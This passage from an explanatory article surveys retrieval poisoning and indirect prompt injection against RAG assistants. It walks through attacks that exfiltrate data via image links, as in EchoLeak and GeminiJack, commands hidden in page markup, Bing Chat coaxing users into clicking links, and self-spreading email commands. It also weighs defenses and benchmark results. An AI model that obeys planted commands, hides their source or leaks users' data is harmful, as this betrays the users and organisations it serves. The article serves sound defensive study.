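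With eight honest passages and two planted ones, the theorem applies only if the checker wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. The researchers' checker is wrong about 9% of the time on a standard test and about 30% of the time on a deliberately difficult one. Those rates include other kinds of mistakes, so they cast doubt on whether the checker meets the condition but don't prove that it fails.

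When a search returns many passages, comparing every set takes too long, so the system draws 20 samples of two passages each, generates an answer from each sample, and checks the answers for contradictions. Higher-ranked passages are more likely to enter a sample. With the paper's settings and 50 passages, the top-ranked passage has about a 10% chance of being picked in each draw, and the lowest-ranked about 0.06%. In a test on Natural Questions, accuracy held up reasonably well until the attacker controlled 40% of the passages. But the attacker's passages were always the lowest-ranked, and the researchers had removed irrelevant passages beforehand.

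The approach assumes that higher-ranked passages tend to be more reliable. Shen and colleagues have web search in mind, where companies have spent over two decades making it hard for spam to reach the top. But a company's own index usually ranks passages by similarity to the question. The leave search might return the 2022 policy first, the current policy second and the poisoned wiki page third. All three contradict each other, so each consistent set has only one member, and the system picks the 2022 policy because it ranks highest. If the attacker plants two pages that agree on 30 weeks, the system picks those regardless of rank, because it compares the size of the sets first. The sampling version can instead weight passages by who wrote them, which would suit this company better.

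### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Once someone notices a wrong answer, the company has to find the passage responsible. Xu and colleagues list two tools for this. RAGForensics traces a malicious answer to particular passages, and *Who Taught the Lie?* uses the search results and the response to score how responsible each passage is. These tools help only if someone reports the answer, and an employee who believes the "30 weeks" answer won't report it.

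Deleting a whole passage can remove useful text, so *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) tries to find the exact words that caused the error. Its tool logs the question, the answer, each document's identity and the exact text in the prompt. When a user reports a problem, the tool hides suspicious parts of the logged passages and runs the model again. If the false answer disappears when one sentence is hidden, that sentence probably caused it. The company could then delete the claim about 30 weeks and keep the wiki's practical advice. The tool doesn't need access to the model's parameters, so it would also work with a rented model.

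Cui and Liu tested the method with five kinds of attack and six language models, and report that it gave the best balance between finding the planted words and not flagging too much other text. However, when several passages support the same false answer, hiding one may not change the answer. The method also measures how text influences the answer, not whether the text is malicious, so it would flag the 2022 policy just as readily if that had caused the error. A person would still have to decide whether to delete the text, correct it or mark it as outdated.

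### How strong the evidence is

Zhang and colleagues tested several defenses under the same conditions, using GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved passages. The first three columns of figures give attack success rates on Natural Questions, and the last gives the share of correct answers under PoisonedRAG.

| Defense | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | Refusal attack | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 87% | 27% |
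| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 88% | 27% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 11% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 1% | 68% |

The perplexity filter was useless, as expected, because the planted text was fluent. TrustRAG's result is impressive, but the test conditions suited it. PoisonedRAG's planted passages took nearly all five places in the prompt, so the clustering step had an obvious group to find. Removing them would have left hardly any genuine evidence, so most of the 68% correct answers probably came from the model's parametric knowledge, which TrustRAG also uses. That knowledge wouldn't include one company's parental leave terms.

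An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack around it, for example by planting a single passage or writing five that differ in wording and length. Xu and colleagues found that few defenses have been tested against adaptive attackers, and named RobustRAG and RAGShield as notable exceptions. Without such a test, a low attack success rate may only mean that the attacker did not try to get past the defense.

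Their survey covers 135 studies published up to April 2026, of which 64 mainly present attacks, 56 defenses and 15 evaluations. In 42 cases the attack begins in the corpus, but only 4 defenses act there, and two of those are the tracing tools, which are used after the damage is done. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in 152 papers, with poisoning attacks making up 28.4% of the literature and general defense frameworks 14.9%.

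The gap is smaller than 42 to 4 suggests, because later defenses such as RobustRAG also work against text planted in the corpus, and because ordinary measures such as write permissions and editorial review rarely lead to research papers. The gap is more worrying for attacks with broad aims, such as shifting opinions across many questions or extracting as much of the corpus as possible. Of the 64 attack studies, 31 cover such attacks, compared with 2 of the 56 defense studies. Both of those defenses protect private data, so none of the surveyed defenses mainly addresses planted text meant for questions that the attacker can't predict.

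Published success rates can't show which defense is best, because they measure different things. RobustRAG's 69–71% is the share of answers that no single planted passage can spoil. RAGPart measures how often a poisoned document reached the search results, whether or not it affected the model's answer.

Results for the same defense against the same attack can differ widely between studies. In Xiang and colleagues' own experiments on Natural Questions, where the attacker controlled one passage in ten, PoisonedRAG succeeded against the keyword version of RobustRAG 9–12% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, where the attacker controlled nearly every passage, it succeeded 31% of the time.

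## How can retrieved text give the model instructions?

Most of the planted passages described so far made a false claim, such as 30 weeks of parental leave, and succeeded if the model repeated it. A passage can also contain a command. Indirect prompt injection happens when the model follows that command as though the user or the developer had given it. It is indirect because the attacker only has to put the text where a search will find it, without sending anything to the model directly.

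### Why a passage can act as an instruction

The prompt for the parental leave question has instructions at the top, then three passages, then the question. A person can easily tell these parts apart, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens. Many systems add markers to show where the developer's instructions end and the user's message begins, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes a model more likely to prioritize the text after certain markers, but nothing in the sequence enforces that priority. Any note the developer adds about who wrote each passage is also just text.

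Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a database program can receive a command with a blank in it and get the text for the blank separately, so nothing a customer types can become a command. A language model has no separate input for data. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Reddy and Gujral (2025) add that developers can't check prompts against a fixed format because prompts are free-form language.

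The parental leave prompt includes a wiki passage with an instruction for readers to inform their manager early, which the assistant should pass on to the new parent. Suppose an employee adds a sentence to the page telling the assistant to recommend a certain childcare agency in every answer. The model has to infer from the wording that it should report the first instruction and ignore the second.

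The false claim of 30 weeks mainly affects answers about the length of the leave. The command about the childcare agency could affect any answer for which the search returns the wiki page, even if the rest of the answer is correct. If the assistant can also open files or send messages, a command can trigger those actions. Mu and colleagues therefore describe indirect prompt injection as hijacking the model's control flow, the order in which a program carries out its steps.

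Planted text can influence what a user does even if it contains no command. *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) gives the example of an email that falsely announces a colleague's new address. When the user later asks the assistant for that colleague's address, the assistant gives the attacker's, and the user may send confidential messages there.

### From the document to the answer

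A planted command works only if it survives indexing, the search returns it, it reaches the prompt, and the model follows it.

At the first stage, an indexing program often reads a page's underlying code, which can contain text that visitors don't see. Someone who reviews wiki edits by looking at the finished page could therefore approve a command without seeing it, although the program may discard hidden text. At the second stage, a command addressed to an assistant resembles few of the questions people ask, so it usually needs the text around it to rank highly. The indexing program may separate the command from that text when it splits the document. A reranker or a small k can then keep the passage out of the prompt. Even if the passage reaches the prompt, the model may ignore the command and answer the question.

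Suppose that the chances of getting through the four stages are 80%, 50%, 90% and 40%. The chance of getting through all of them is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.144,

or about one in seven. That protects a single employee reasonably well, but an attacker may need only one success. If the attacker sent the command to 20 employees and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.856²⁰, or about 96%.

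De Stefano and colleagues tested whole applications to measure how much an attack's success rate falls from stage to stage. Their planted documents contained false answers rather than commands, so the last stage was the model accepting a claim, but the earlier stages are the same for both kinds of attack. They used 119 questions, each with one genuine document that contained the answer, and mixed these documents with 3,000 unrelated ones. Without an attack, their standard system answered 74.8% of the questions correctly.

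They then added one planted document per question, without doing anything to raise its ranking. On average, about two of the six pieces of text in the prompt came from planted documents. The system gave only the false answer to 19.3% of the questions, and both the false and the correct answer to another 18.5%. The best of the published attacks they tested raised these figures to 38.7% and 19.3%. De Stefano and colleagues conclude that most attacks succeed about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if responses containing both answers count as successes.

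Splitting the documents explains part of the shrinkage. Most of the attacks added text that made the document resemble the question. When this text came at the start of the document, the system gave the false answer alone 18.3% of the time on average, no more often than with an unaltered document. When it came right before the false answer, so that the two usually stayed together, the average was 27.4%.

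The researchers also built a version with GPT-4 and 12 pieces of text in the prompt, the settings that had seemed most resistant. In that version, getting more planted text into the prompt did not reliably produce more false answers.

| Planted document | Planted pieces in the prompt | Only the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing done to raise its ranking | 3.2 | 21.0% |
| With computed strings of words that resemble the question | 3.5 | 16.8% |
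| With the question copied into it | 3.9 | 31.9% |
| Rewritten by a language model to rank highly and highlight the false answer | 2.7 | 42.9% |

The rewritten documents did the most damage even though they took up the least space, so this attack would have ranked last in a test that measured only the search.

These rates are far below PoisonedRAG's 97%, mainly because that attack used five passages per question. De Stefano and colleagues reached about 60% with six planted documents and one genuine one.

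### The first demonstrations

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection. It compared putting untrusted text in a prompt to running untrusted code. It also listed what an attacker could do this way, including stealing private data, committing fraud, spreading malware, distorting answers and disabling the service.

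The researchers tested this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, and on small applications of their own. To avoid exposing the public, they put the commands in web pages on their own computers and opened the pages in a browser whose sidebar let Bing Chat read them.

In one test, the planted text instructed Bing Chat to find out the user's real name. Bing Chat answered a question about the weather, asked about the user's plans for the next day and then about their job, and later used the answers to persuade them to open a link. It came up with this conversation itself, working from the goal in the planted text. In another test, a command kept *The New York Times* out of Bing Chat's answers, and Bing Chat searched for evidence that the newspaper was unreliable.

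Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat followed commands on a page even though its filters would have stopped the same commands if a user had typed them. It usually kept following them for the rest of the conversation. The researchers did not measure success rates, so their demonstrations don't show how often such commands would work. Commands aimed at a code-writing assistant were much less effective inside larger programs.

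### Measuring how often models follow commands

Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, introduced BIPIA, the first benchmark for these attacks. Its five tasks are answering questions about emails, news articles, tables and computer code, and summarizing news. The researchers wrote 250 malicious instructions, some for the text tasks and others for the code task, and placed them at the beginning, middle or end of the outside text. The email test combines 50 emails, 75 instructions and three positions to produce 11,250 prompts.

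All 25 models followed some of the commands, with an average attack success rate of 11.8%. GPT-4 had the highest rate at 31.0%, followed by GPT-3.5-turbo at 26.2%. On text tasks, more capable models were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they are better at following instructions of any kind. Exceptions included WizardLM-70B, which ranked third for general ability but followed only 8.0% of the commands. The researchers found no such relationship for code. A low rate can also mean that a model is too weak to carry out the command.

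Commands worked best at the end of the outside text. They also worked better in summarization than in the other text tasks, and Yi and colleagues suggest that position explains this too. Nothing followed the outside text in the summarization prompts, while the user's question came last in the question-answering prompts. In Shen and colleagues' later tests, the end was also the more damaging position for biographies, but not for short answers.

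Yi and colleagues propose that these failures occur because models have difficulty distinguishing information from instructions and have not learned not to follow instructions in outside text. They put the text directly in the prompt, so their results concern only the fourth stage. The results also describe models from 2023, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested the whole path from web page to answer with a benchmark called OpenRAG-Soc. It has 6,200 pages that resemble social media posts, with commands placed in parts of a page that indexing programs commonly keep. The system retrieved five passages per question by default, and its prompt included a rule against following any instructions in them. The table shows how often the models followed the planted command anyway.

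| Where the command was | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Text that the page's formatting hides | 34.0% |
| Text positioned outside the visible page | 30.1% |
| Descriptions of images | 27.8% |
| Text with characters that take up no space | 23.2% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% |
| Average | 24.9% |

A combination of countermeasures reduced the average to 4.7%. In 49% of the attacks that remained, the command was in the main text of the page, so hiding it was not essential.

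Guo and Wei then planted commands in 2,350 real blog posts, forum pages and product documents. Without countermeasures, the original commands succeeded 22.7% of the time, and commands adapted to the system succeeded 28.9% of the time.

These tests used four open language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, none of them among the strongest of 2026. The paper is also very short, and it says human raters checked 1,200 responses, but its breakdown totals 1,400. The differences between hiding places are large enough to take seriously, though the figures aren't reliable to the decimal place.

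### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. It searches the emails and files an employee can access, so anyone who can email that employee can add a document to its corpus. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs used this to build an attack called EchoLeak.

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email from outside the organization. Microsoft had a classifier to catch commands aimed at Copilot, but the email was worded like a request to its human recipient, and the classifier missed it. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so that the answer would not reveal the command's source.

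Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant. The search then returned the email along with internal material, and Copilot put both in the same context. The email's command was to pick out the most sensitive details. The sender had no right to see the internal material, but Copilot could read it on the employee's behalf. Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), calls this an "LLM Scope Violation".

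The data still needed a way out, since Copilot couldn't send emails on its own. A web address can carry data, because the owner of a website receives the full address whenever someone's browser requests it. The command therefore had Copilot write an address that contained the stolen details. Microsoft had two safeguards against this:

- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognize every way of writing a link.
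- A browser policy allowed images to load only from approved sites. One of those belonged to Microsoft Teams and could fetch other web addresses on request, so it could pass the data on to the attacker.

Images mattered because a browser loads them without a click. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that EchoLeak was the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The term can mislead, because the employee still had to ask Copilot a question.

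Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on June 11. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. These changes block particular ways for malicious instructions to get in and data to get out, but they don't give the model a reliable way to distinguish a command from other text.

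Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral base their account on Aim Labs' description, and neither includes a success rate, so it's unclear how reliably the attack would have worked across companies and questions.

### Similar flaws, and attacks in use

GeminiJack was a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Noma Security discovered it in June 2025 and told Google the same day. An attacker could plant a command in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. According to SC Media, an employee's routine search would then retrieve the command, which contained instructions for Gemini to search for other company data and put the results in the address of an image.

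Noma called the flaw "an architectural weakness", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* reports that Google separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, the search product involved. That change went beyond a new filter, which suggests that Google at least partly agreed with Noma.

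The security company Rein Security says it found flaws in a large retailer's shopping assistant on March 12, 2026, and reported them the next day. It says the retailer had not fixed them by July 16. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the attack began with a feature that compares products using text from outside websites. Rein Security says the attack ended with the researchers running their own code on the systems behind the assistant.

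That would be more serious than a data leak, but the evidence is weak. Rein Security did not name the retailer, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. The researchers also relied heavily on the app's ordinary search field, where an attacker would type commands directly, so only part of the attack depended on retrieved text.

All three cases are demonstrations by researchers. There is much less evidence of real attacks through retrieved text. Greshake and colleagues mention people who put instructions for chatbots on their personal web pages, which is real use but hardly an attack. Help Net Security describes a more serious incident in July 2025, when an update to Amazon's coding assistant contained a command to delete files and cloud data. However, the command arrived in the software update, not through retrieval. Amazon issued a patch two days later.

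The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring. A successful theft could look like a broken image and a slightly odd answer, and few employees would report either. Researchers have good reason to publish what they find, so most public reports would describe demonstrations even if real attacks were fairly common.

### What determines the harm

The damage that injected instructions can do depends mostly on the system around the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. EchoLeak exploited all three, and Willison writes that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products.

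The next table applies this to five possible versions of the example company's assistant. In each one, the search returns a page with a planted command, and the model follows it.

| What the assistant can read | How data can leave | What a person has to do | Worst likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and the wiki | It can't | Ask a question | A manipulated answer |
| Policies and the wiki | Links in the answer | Ask a question and click | The question leaks, or the link leads to a fraudulent site |
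| The employee's emails and files as well | Links in the answer | Ask a question and click | Private data leaks |
| The employee's emails and files as well | Images that load automatically | Ask a question | Private data leaks unnoticed |
| The employee's emails and files as well | Emails that it writes and sends itself | Nothing, if it handles new mail automatically | Private data leaks, and the command spreads |

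The fourth row differs from the third only in how the answer appears on the screen, but that difference removes the employee's last chance to stop the theft. Even in the third row, the employee may miss that chance, because the same command can tell the model to make the link look helpful, as Bing Chat did in Greshake and colleagues' test.

Researchers have also demonstrated what the last row describes. Help Net Security describes Morris II, a command in an email that entered an email assistant's RAG database. The assistant then wrote emails containing private information and the same command, which could infect other assistants. *SoK* (2026), an overview of systems in which a model runs its own searches, warns that commands the model follows can also change the system's plans or make it use tools the user never asked for.

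In the first row, data can't be stolen because there is no way to send it out, but the answer can still do harm. In an example from Yi and colleagues, a command in outside text led GPT-4 to recommend fake antivirus software. The command about the childcare agency works the same way. It succeeds if an employee trusts the recommendation, and it needs no private data or links.

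## What stops a model from acting on instructions in retrieved text?

No known defense always stops a model from following instructions planted in retrieved text. Developers can make this less likely by marking retrieved text, training the model or screening passages. They can also limit what the model can do if it does follow them. These limits give firmer protection, but only against harmful actions, and they make the assistant less useful.

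### Marking retrieved text

Spotlighting changes the appearance of retrieved text so that the model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. In each, the prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text.

- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the text.
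- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, as in "Employees^may^take^20^weeks".
- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

Microsoft researchers tested delimiters, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 documents that each contained a command to reply with a single keyword. Without a defense, GPT-3.5-Turbo obeyed more than half the time when it summarized the documents. Telling it to ignore such commands made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to about 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the task was to answer questions about a document, which is closer to RAG, GPT-3.5-Turbo still obeyed 8.0% of the time with datamarking, and GPT-4 obeyed 1.0% of the time.

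Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four benchmarks of ordinary language tasks. Encoding lowered them a lot because the model made mistakes when decoding the text. GPT-4 handled most tasks well with encoded text.

These results come from testing models from 2023 against variations on one simple command. A real attacker may know which marker the system uses, so Hines and colleagues recommend a new random marker for every request. With five symbols from a set of 30, there are 30⁵ = 24.3 million possible markers, so an attacker is very unlikely to guess the right one.

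They also say they don't know why spotlighting works. Google later tried a version in Gemini that inserts markers every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted command, and that it mostly preserved the quality of summaries. If that explanation is right, the markers may just make the command harder for the model to recognize, without teaching it where the retrieved text begins and ends.

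### Training models to rank instructions

Another approach is to train the model to give some sources more authority than others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, compares existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full control of the machine. The paper proposes giving instructions different levels of privilege, as real operating systems do with programs, so that a model follows the more privileged source when two instructions conflict.

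In the parental leave assistant, the developer would rank above the employee, and the employee above the wiki page. If the page told the model to reveal the developer's instructions, the model would follow the developer's rule against it. The planted recommendation for a childcare agency is harder to stop because it doesn't contradict anything the developer or the employee wrote, so training also has to teach the model to ignore commands in retrieved text unless someone with more authority asked it to follow them. But a model that ignored every command in retrieved text couldn't help an employee who wants it to go through the steps on the wiki page.

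The original method had three levels, and its developers trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends this to five levels and penalizes a violation more heavily when it overrides a higher level.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override the developer's or the system's instructions in the company's own tests of the hierarchy. Because those attacks come from the user, the result doesn't show how well the model resists commands in documents.

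### Training on injected examples

StruQ and SecAlign train models on documents with planted commands. In *StruQ* (2024), a program puts the developer's prompt and the outside data into separate, marked parts of the input. Training teaches the model to follow instructions in the first part and ignore those in the second.

*SecAlign* (2024) trains the model on pairs of responses to an input that contains a planted command. One response does the intended task and the other obeys the command. Training makes the first more probable relative to the second.

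Both papers report that their models resisted commands written by people and lost little or no usefulness. Commands that a program had optimized against the model were harder to resist. They succeeded 89–97% of the time against undefended models, and SecAlign reduced their success rate to less than a quarter of the rate with StruQ.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested the released models on a wider range of tasks and found them much weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, an existing attack scored above 0.80 against StruQ on both benchmarks and 0.72 against SecAlign on one of them. StruQ also seemed to make the model less useful. Its win rate against the original Llama model was 36.4%, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

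This is part of a wider pattern in which tests with adaptive attackers have overturned many published defenses.

Developers of commercial models now train against attackers that keep changing. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to generate new injections, and trains its models to resist them while still completing the legitimate task. In the company's internal tests of commands in outside content, 3.77% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and 0.21% against Astra. The tests use the same automated approach as the training, so they probably overstate the improvement against an unfamiliar attacker.

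Training agents on more attacks can make them easier to hijack, according to research that Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. One danger is that thousands of examples that look different may repeat the same attack.

### Detecting commands before the model acts

A detector examines the retrieved text and flags anything that looks like a planted command. The system can then remove the passage, warn the model or stop. Anthropic calls its detectors probes and runs them in many of its products. According to the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the probes reduced the success rate of attacks on coding tasks from 0.56% to 0.18%.

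Some detectors work much better than others. Anthropic says it tested its browser extension in 2025 against an adaptive attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment. For Claude Opus 4.5, the original safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%.

A small detector may not understand a disguised command that the main model can follow. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* says that a detector as capable as the main model would avoid this weakness but make every prompt slower and more expensive. Detectors do miss commands in practice, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak.

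False alarms are another cost. Suppose the example company has 100,000 passages, of which 10 contain planted commands. A detector that catches 90% of the commands and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless passages would raise

10 × 0.90 + 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 9 + 1,000 = 1,009

alarms, more than 99% of them false. A passage such as "Tell your manager early" could easily be among them. If the system silently removed every flagged passage, employees would lose about 1,000 harmless passages so that the detector could stop nine commands.

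### Keeping retrieved text away from decisions

All these defenses depend on a model recognizing instructions it should not follow. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, instead assumes that the model will sometimes fail to recognize them.

In CaMeL, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of steps. A second model reads the outside text and extracts the information the program needs, but it can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before every action, it checks whether the rules allow data from that source to be used in that way. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with isolating the whole assistant. If an isolated assistant may send email, a planted command can still make it send private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check each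 email separately.

Suppose the parental leave assistant can also send email, and an employee asks it to find out how long parental leave is and send the figure to their manager. The first model writes this plan without seeing any passages:

1. Search the corpus for the length of parental leave.
2. Have the second model extract the number of weeks.
3. Look up the manager's address in the staff directory.
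4. Send the number to that address.

The search returns the staff wiki page, which someone has edited. The next table compares an ordinary assistant, in which one model reads the page and decides what to do, with an assistant that follows the fixed plan. Under the fixed plan, the software accepts only a number as the output of step 2.

| Planted text | Ordinary assistant | Assistant with the fixed plan |
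|---|---|---|
| A command to email the employee's files to an outsider | May send them | Has no step that sends files |
| A command to recommend a childcare agency | May add it to the email | Rejects it because it isn't a number |
| A false claim that leave is 30 weeks | May send "30" | May send "30" |

The last row shows the limit of the design, because the plan runs as intended and still sends the manager a false figure. If the employee had asked for a summary of advice for new parents, the software couldn't have required the answer to be a number, and the childcare recommendation could also have got through. The same applies to a one-sided summary of a political debate. None of these cases involves an unauthorized action, so the rules on actions wouldn't block them. The company would still need trustworthy source records or another defense against planted passages, such as voting across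 the retrieved passages.

A fixed plan also prevents some useful work. An employee can't have the assistant read the wiki page and follow the steps it lists, because those steps would come from untrusted text. The developer could let the plan change after the assistant reads the page, but a planted command could then change it too.

The guarantee also depends on the software that runs the plan. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features of the language make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language built for security. Someone also has to write the rules for each tool, and a rule that lets any passage supply an email address would undo much of the protection.

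### Links, permissions and approval

Simpler limits suit an assistant that only answers questions. The program that displays the answer can remove outside links and block images, whatever the model writes. This closes the route that EchoLeak used to get data out, as long as the program recognizes every form of link and no approved site passes data on. Readers also lose useful links. To keep citations working, the program can have the model choose a document from the index and then build the link itself, so the model never writes the address.

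Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access its task requires. An assistant that answers questions about leave needs to read the policies, but it doesn't need access to anyone's inbox or the ability to send email. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI similarly recommends that users give agents specific instructions instead of broad access.

Permissions can also depend on what the model is reading. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it processes. An employee's assistant that reads a stranger's email would then lose access to any tool the stranger may not use, so it could no longer check the employee's calendar and reply. According to The Record, one of the people behind the idea acknowledged that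 it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Human approval lets the assistant keep more of its abilities. OpenAI tested a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. The tests used simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so they cover ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

| Unintended outcomes | Without the policy | With the policy |
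|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all kinds | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, data sent to the wrong party | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped the older model a lot and Astra only slightly. The policy is also just text in the prompt, so a model that follows a planted command might not stop to ask the user first. Software can instead hold every outgoing email until the user clicks "send", whatever the model does. This works only if the user reads the message, and someone who approves 50 harmless emails a day may not look closely at the next one.

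### Test results in 2026

The main public results come from developers' system cards and from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. Gray Swan worked with several developers and government institutes to build a benchmark from attacks that people submitted in a competition. The attacks are designed to make a model do something harmful, such as stealing data or transferring money, while it writes code, uses tools or operates a computer.

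Gray Swan launched its own public tracker in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes each model's rate as the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the attacks adapted to each model. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself and controls the conclusions, though it also works with the companies whose models it ranks.

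The table gives Claude Opus 5's results with extended reasoning turned on. "Safeguards" means added protection outside the model, such as detectors.

| Model and source | Setting | Attacker | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no safeguards (Anthropic) | Coding, tools, computer use | Fixed set of 1,130 attacks | 1 | 0.2% |
| The same | The same | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
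| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Coding | Adaptive, developed on earlier models | 200 per scenario | 13 of 40 scenarios, or 4 with detectors |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Computer use | Adaptive | 200 per scenario | 1 of 14 scenarios, with or without detectors |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Web browsing | Adaptive | 10 per scenario | 11 of 129 scenarios, or 0 with all safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards (OpenAI) | Coding, tools, computer use | Fixed set of 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
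| Gemini 4 Argon (iAfrica) | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 different attacks | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (iAfrica) | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 different attacks | 15 | 94.3% |

The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's set of attacks was larger and included newer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which both companies tested, scored 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Within each company's tests, the newer model clearly did better than its predecessor. Opus 5 scored 2.0%, for example, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

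But newer or more capable models are not always safer. In the browsing test without safeguards, attacks succeeded at least once in 71 of 129 scenarios against Claude Mythos 5 and in 9 against Claude Sonnet 5. With all safeguards on, no attack succeeded against either model. The safeguards included a detector that checks incoming text and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and an attack had to get past both.

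The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases that possibility on zero failures in 129 browsing scenarios. This is a very good result, but it is compatible with a real failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at which there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). The calculation also assumes the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will try, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

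However, its adaptive tests let the attacker practice on the test scenarios and try many times without anyone noticing, which real attackers can rarely do.

These tests all count harmful actions, so none of them is quite about RAG. A model that recommended the childcare agency in every answer could still get a perfect score.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

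1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.366 = 0.634,

or about 63%. To keep the chance below 1% over 100 attempts, the rate for a single attempt would have to be about 0.01%.

Repeated prompt injection attempts aren't independent of one another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on the 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The model apparently resisted nearly every attempt in some scenarios and gave in quickly in others.

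The setting can matter even more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Because a rate from one setting doesn't apply to another, a company would have to test its own assistant with its own tools.

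### Can anyone remove the problem?

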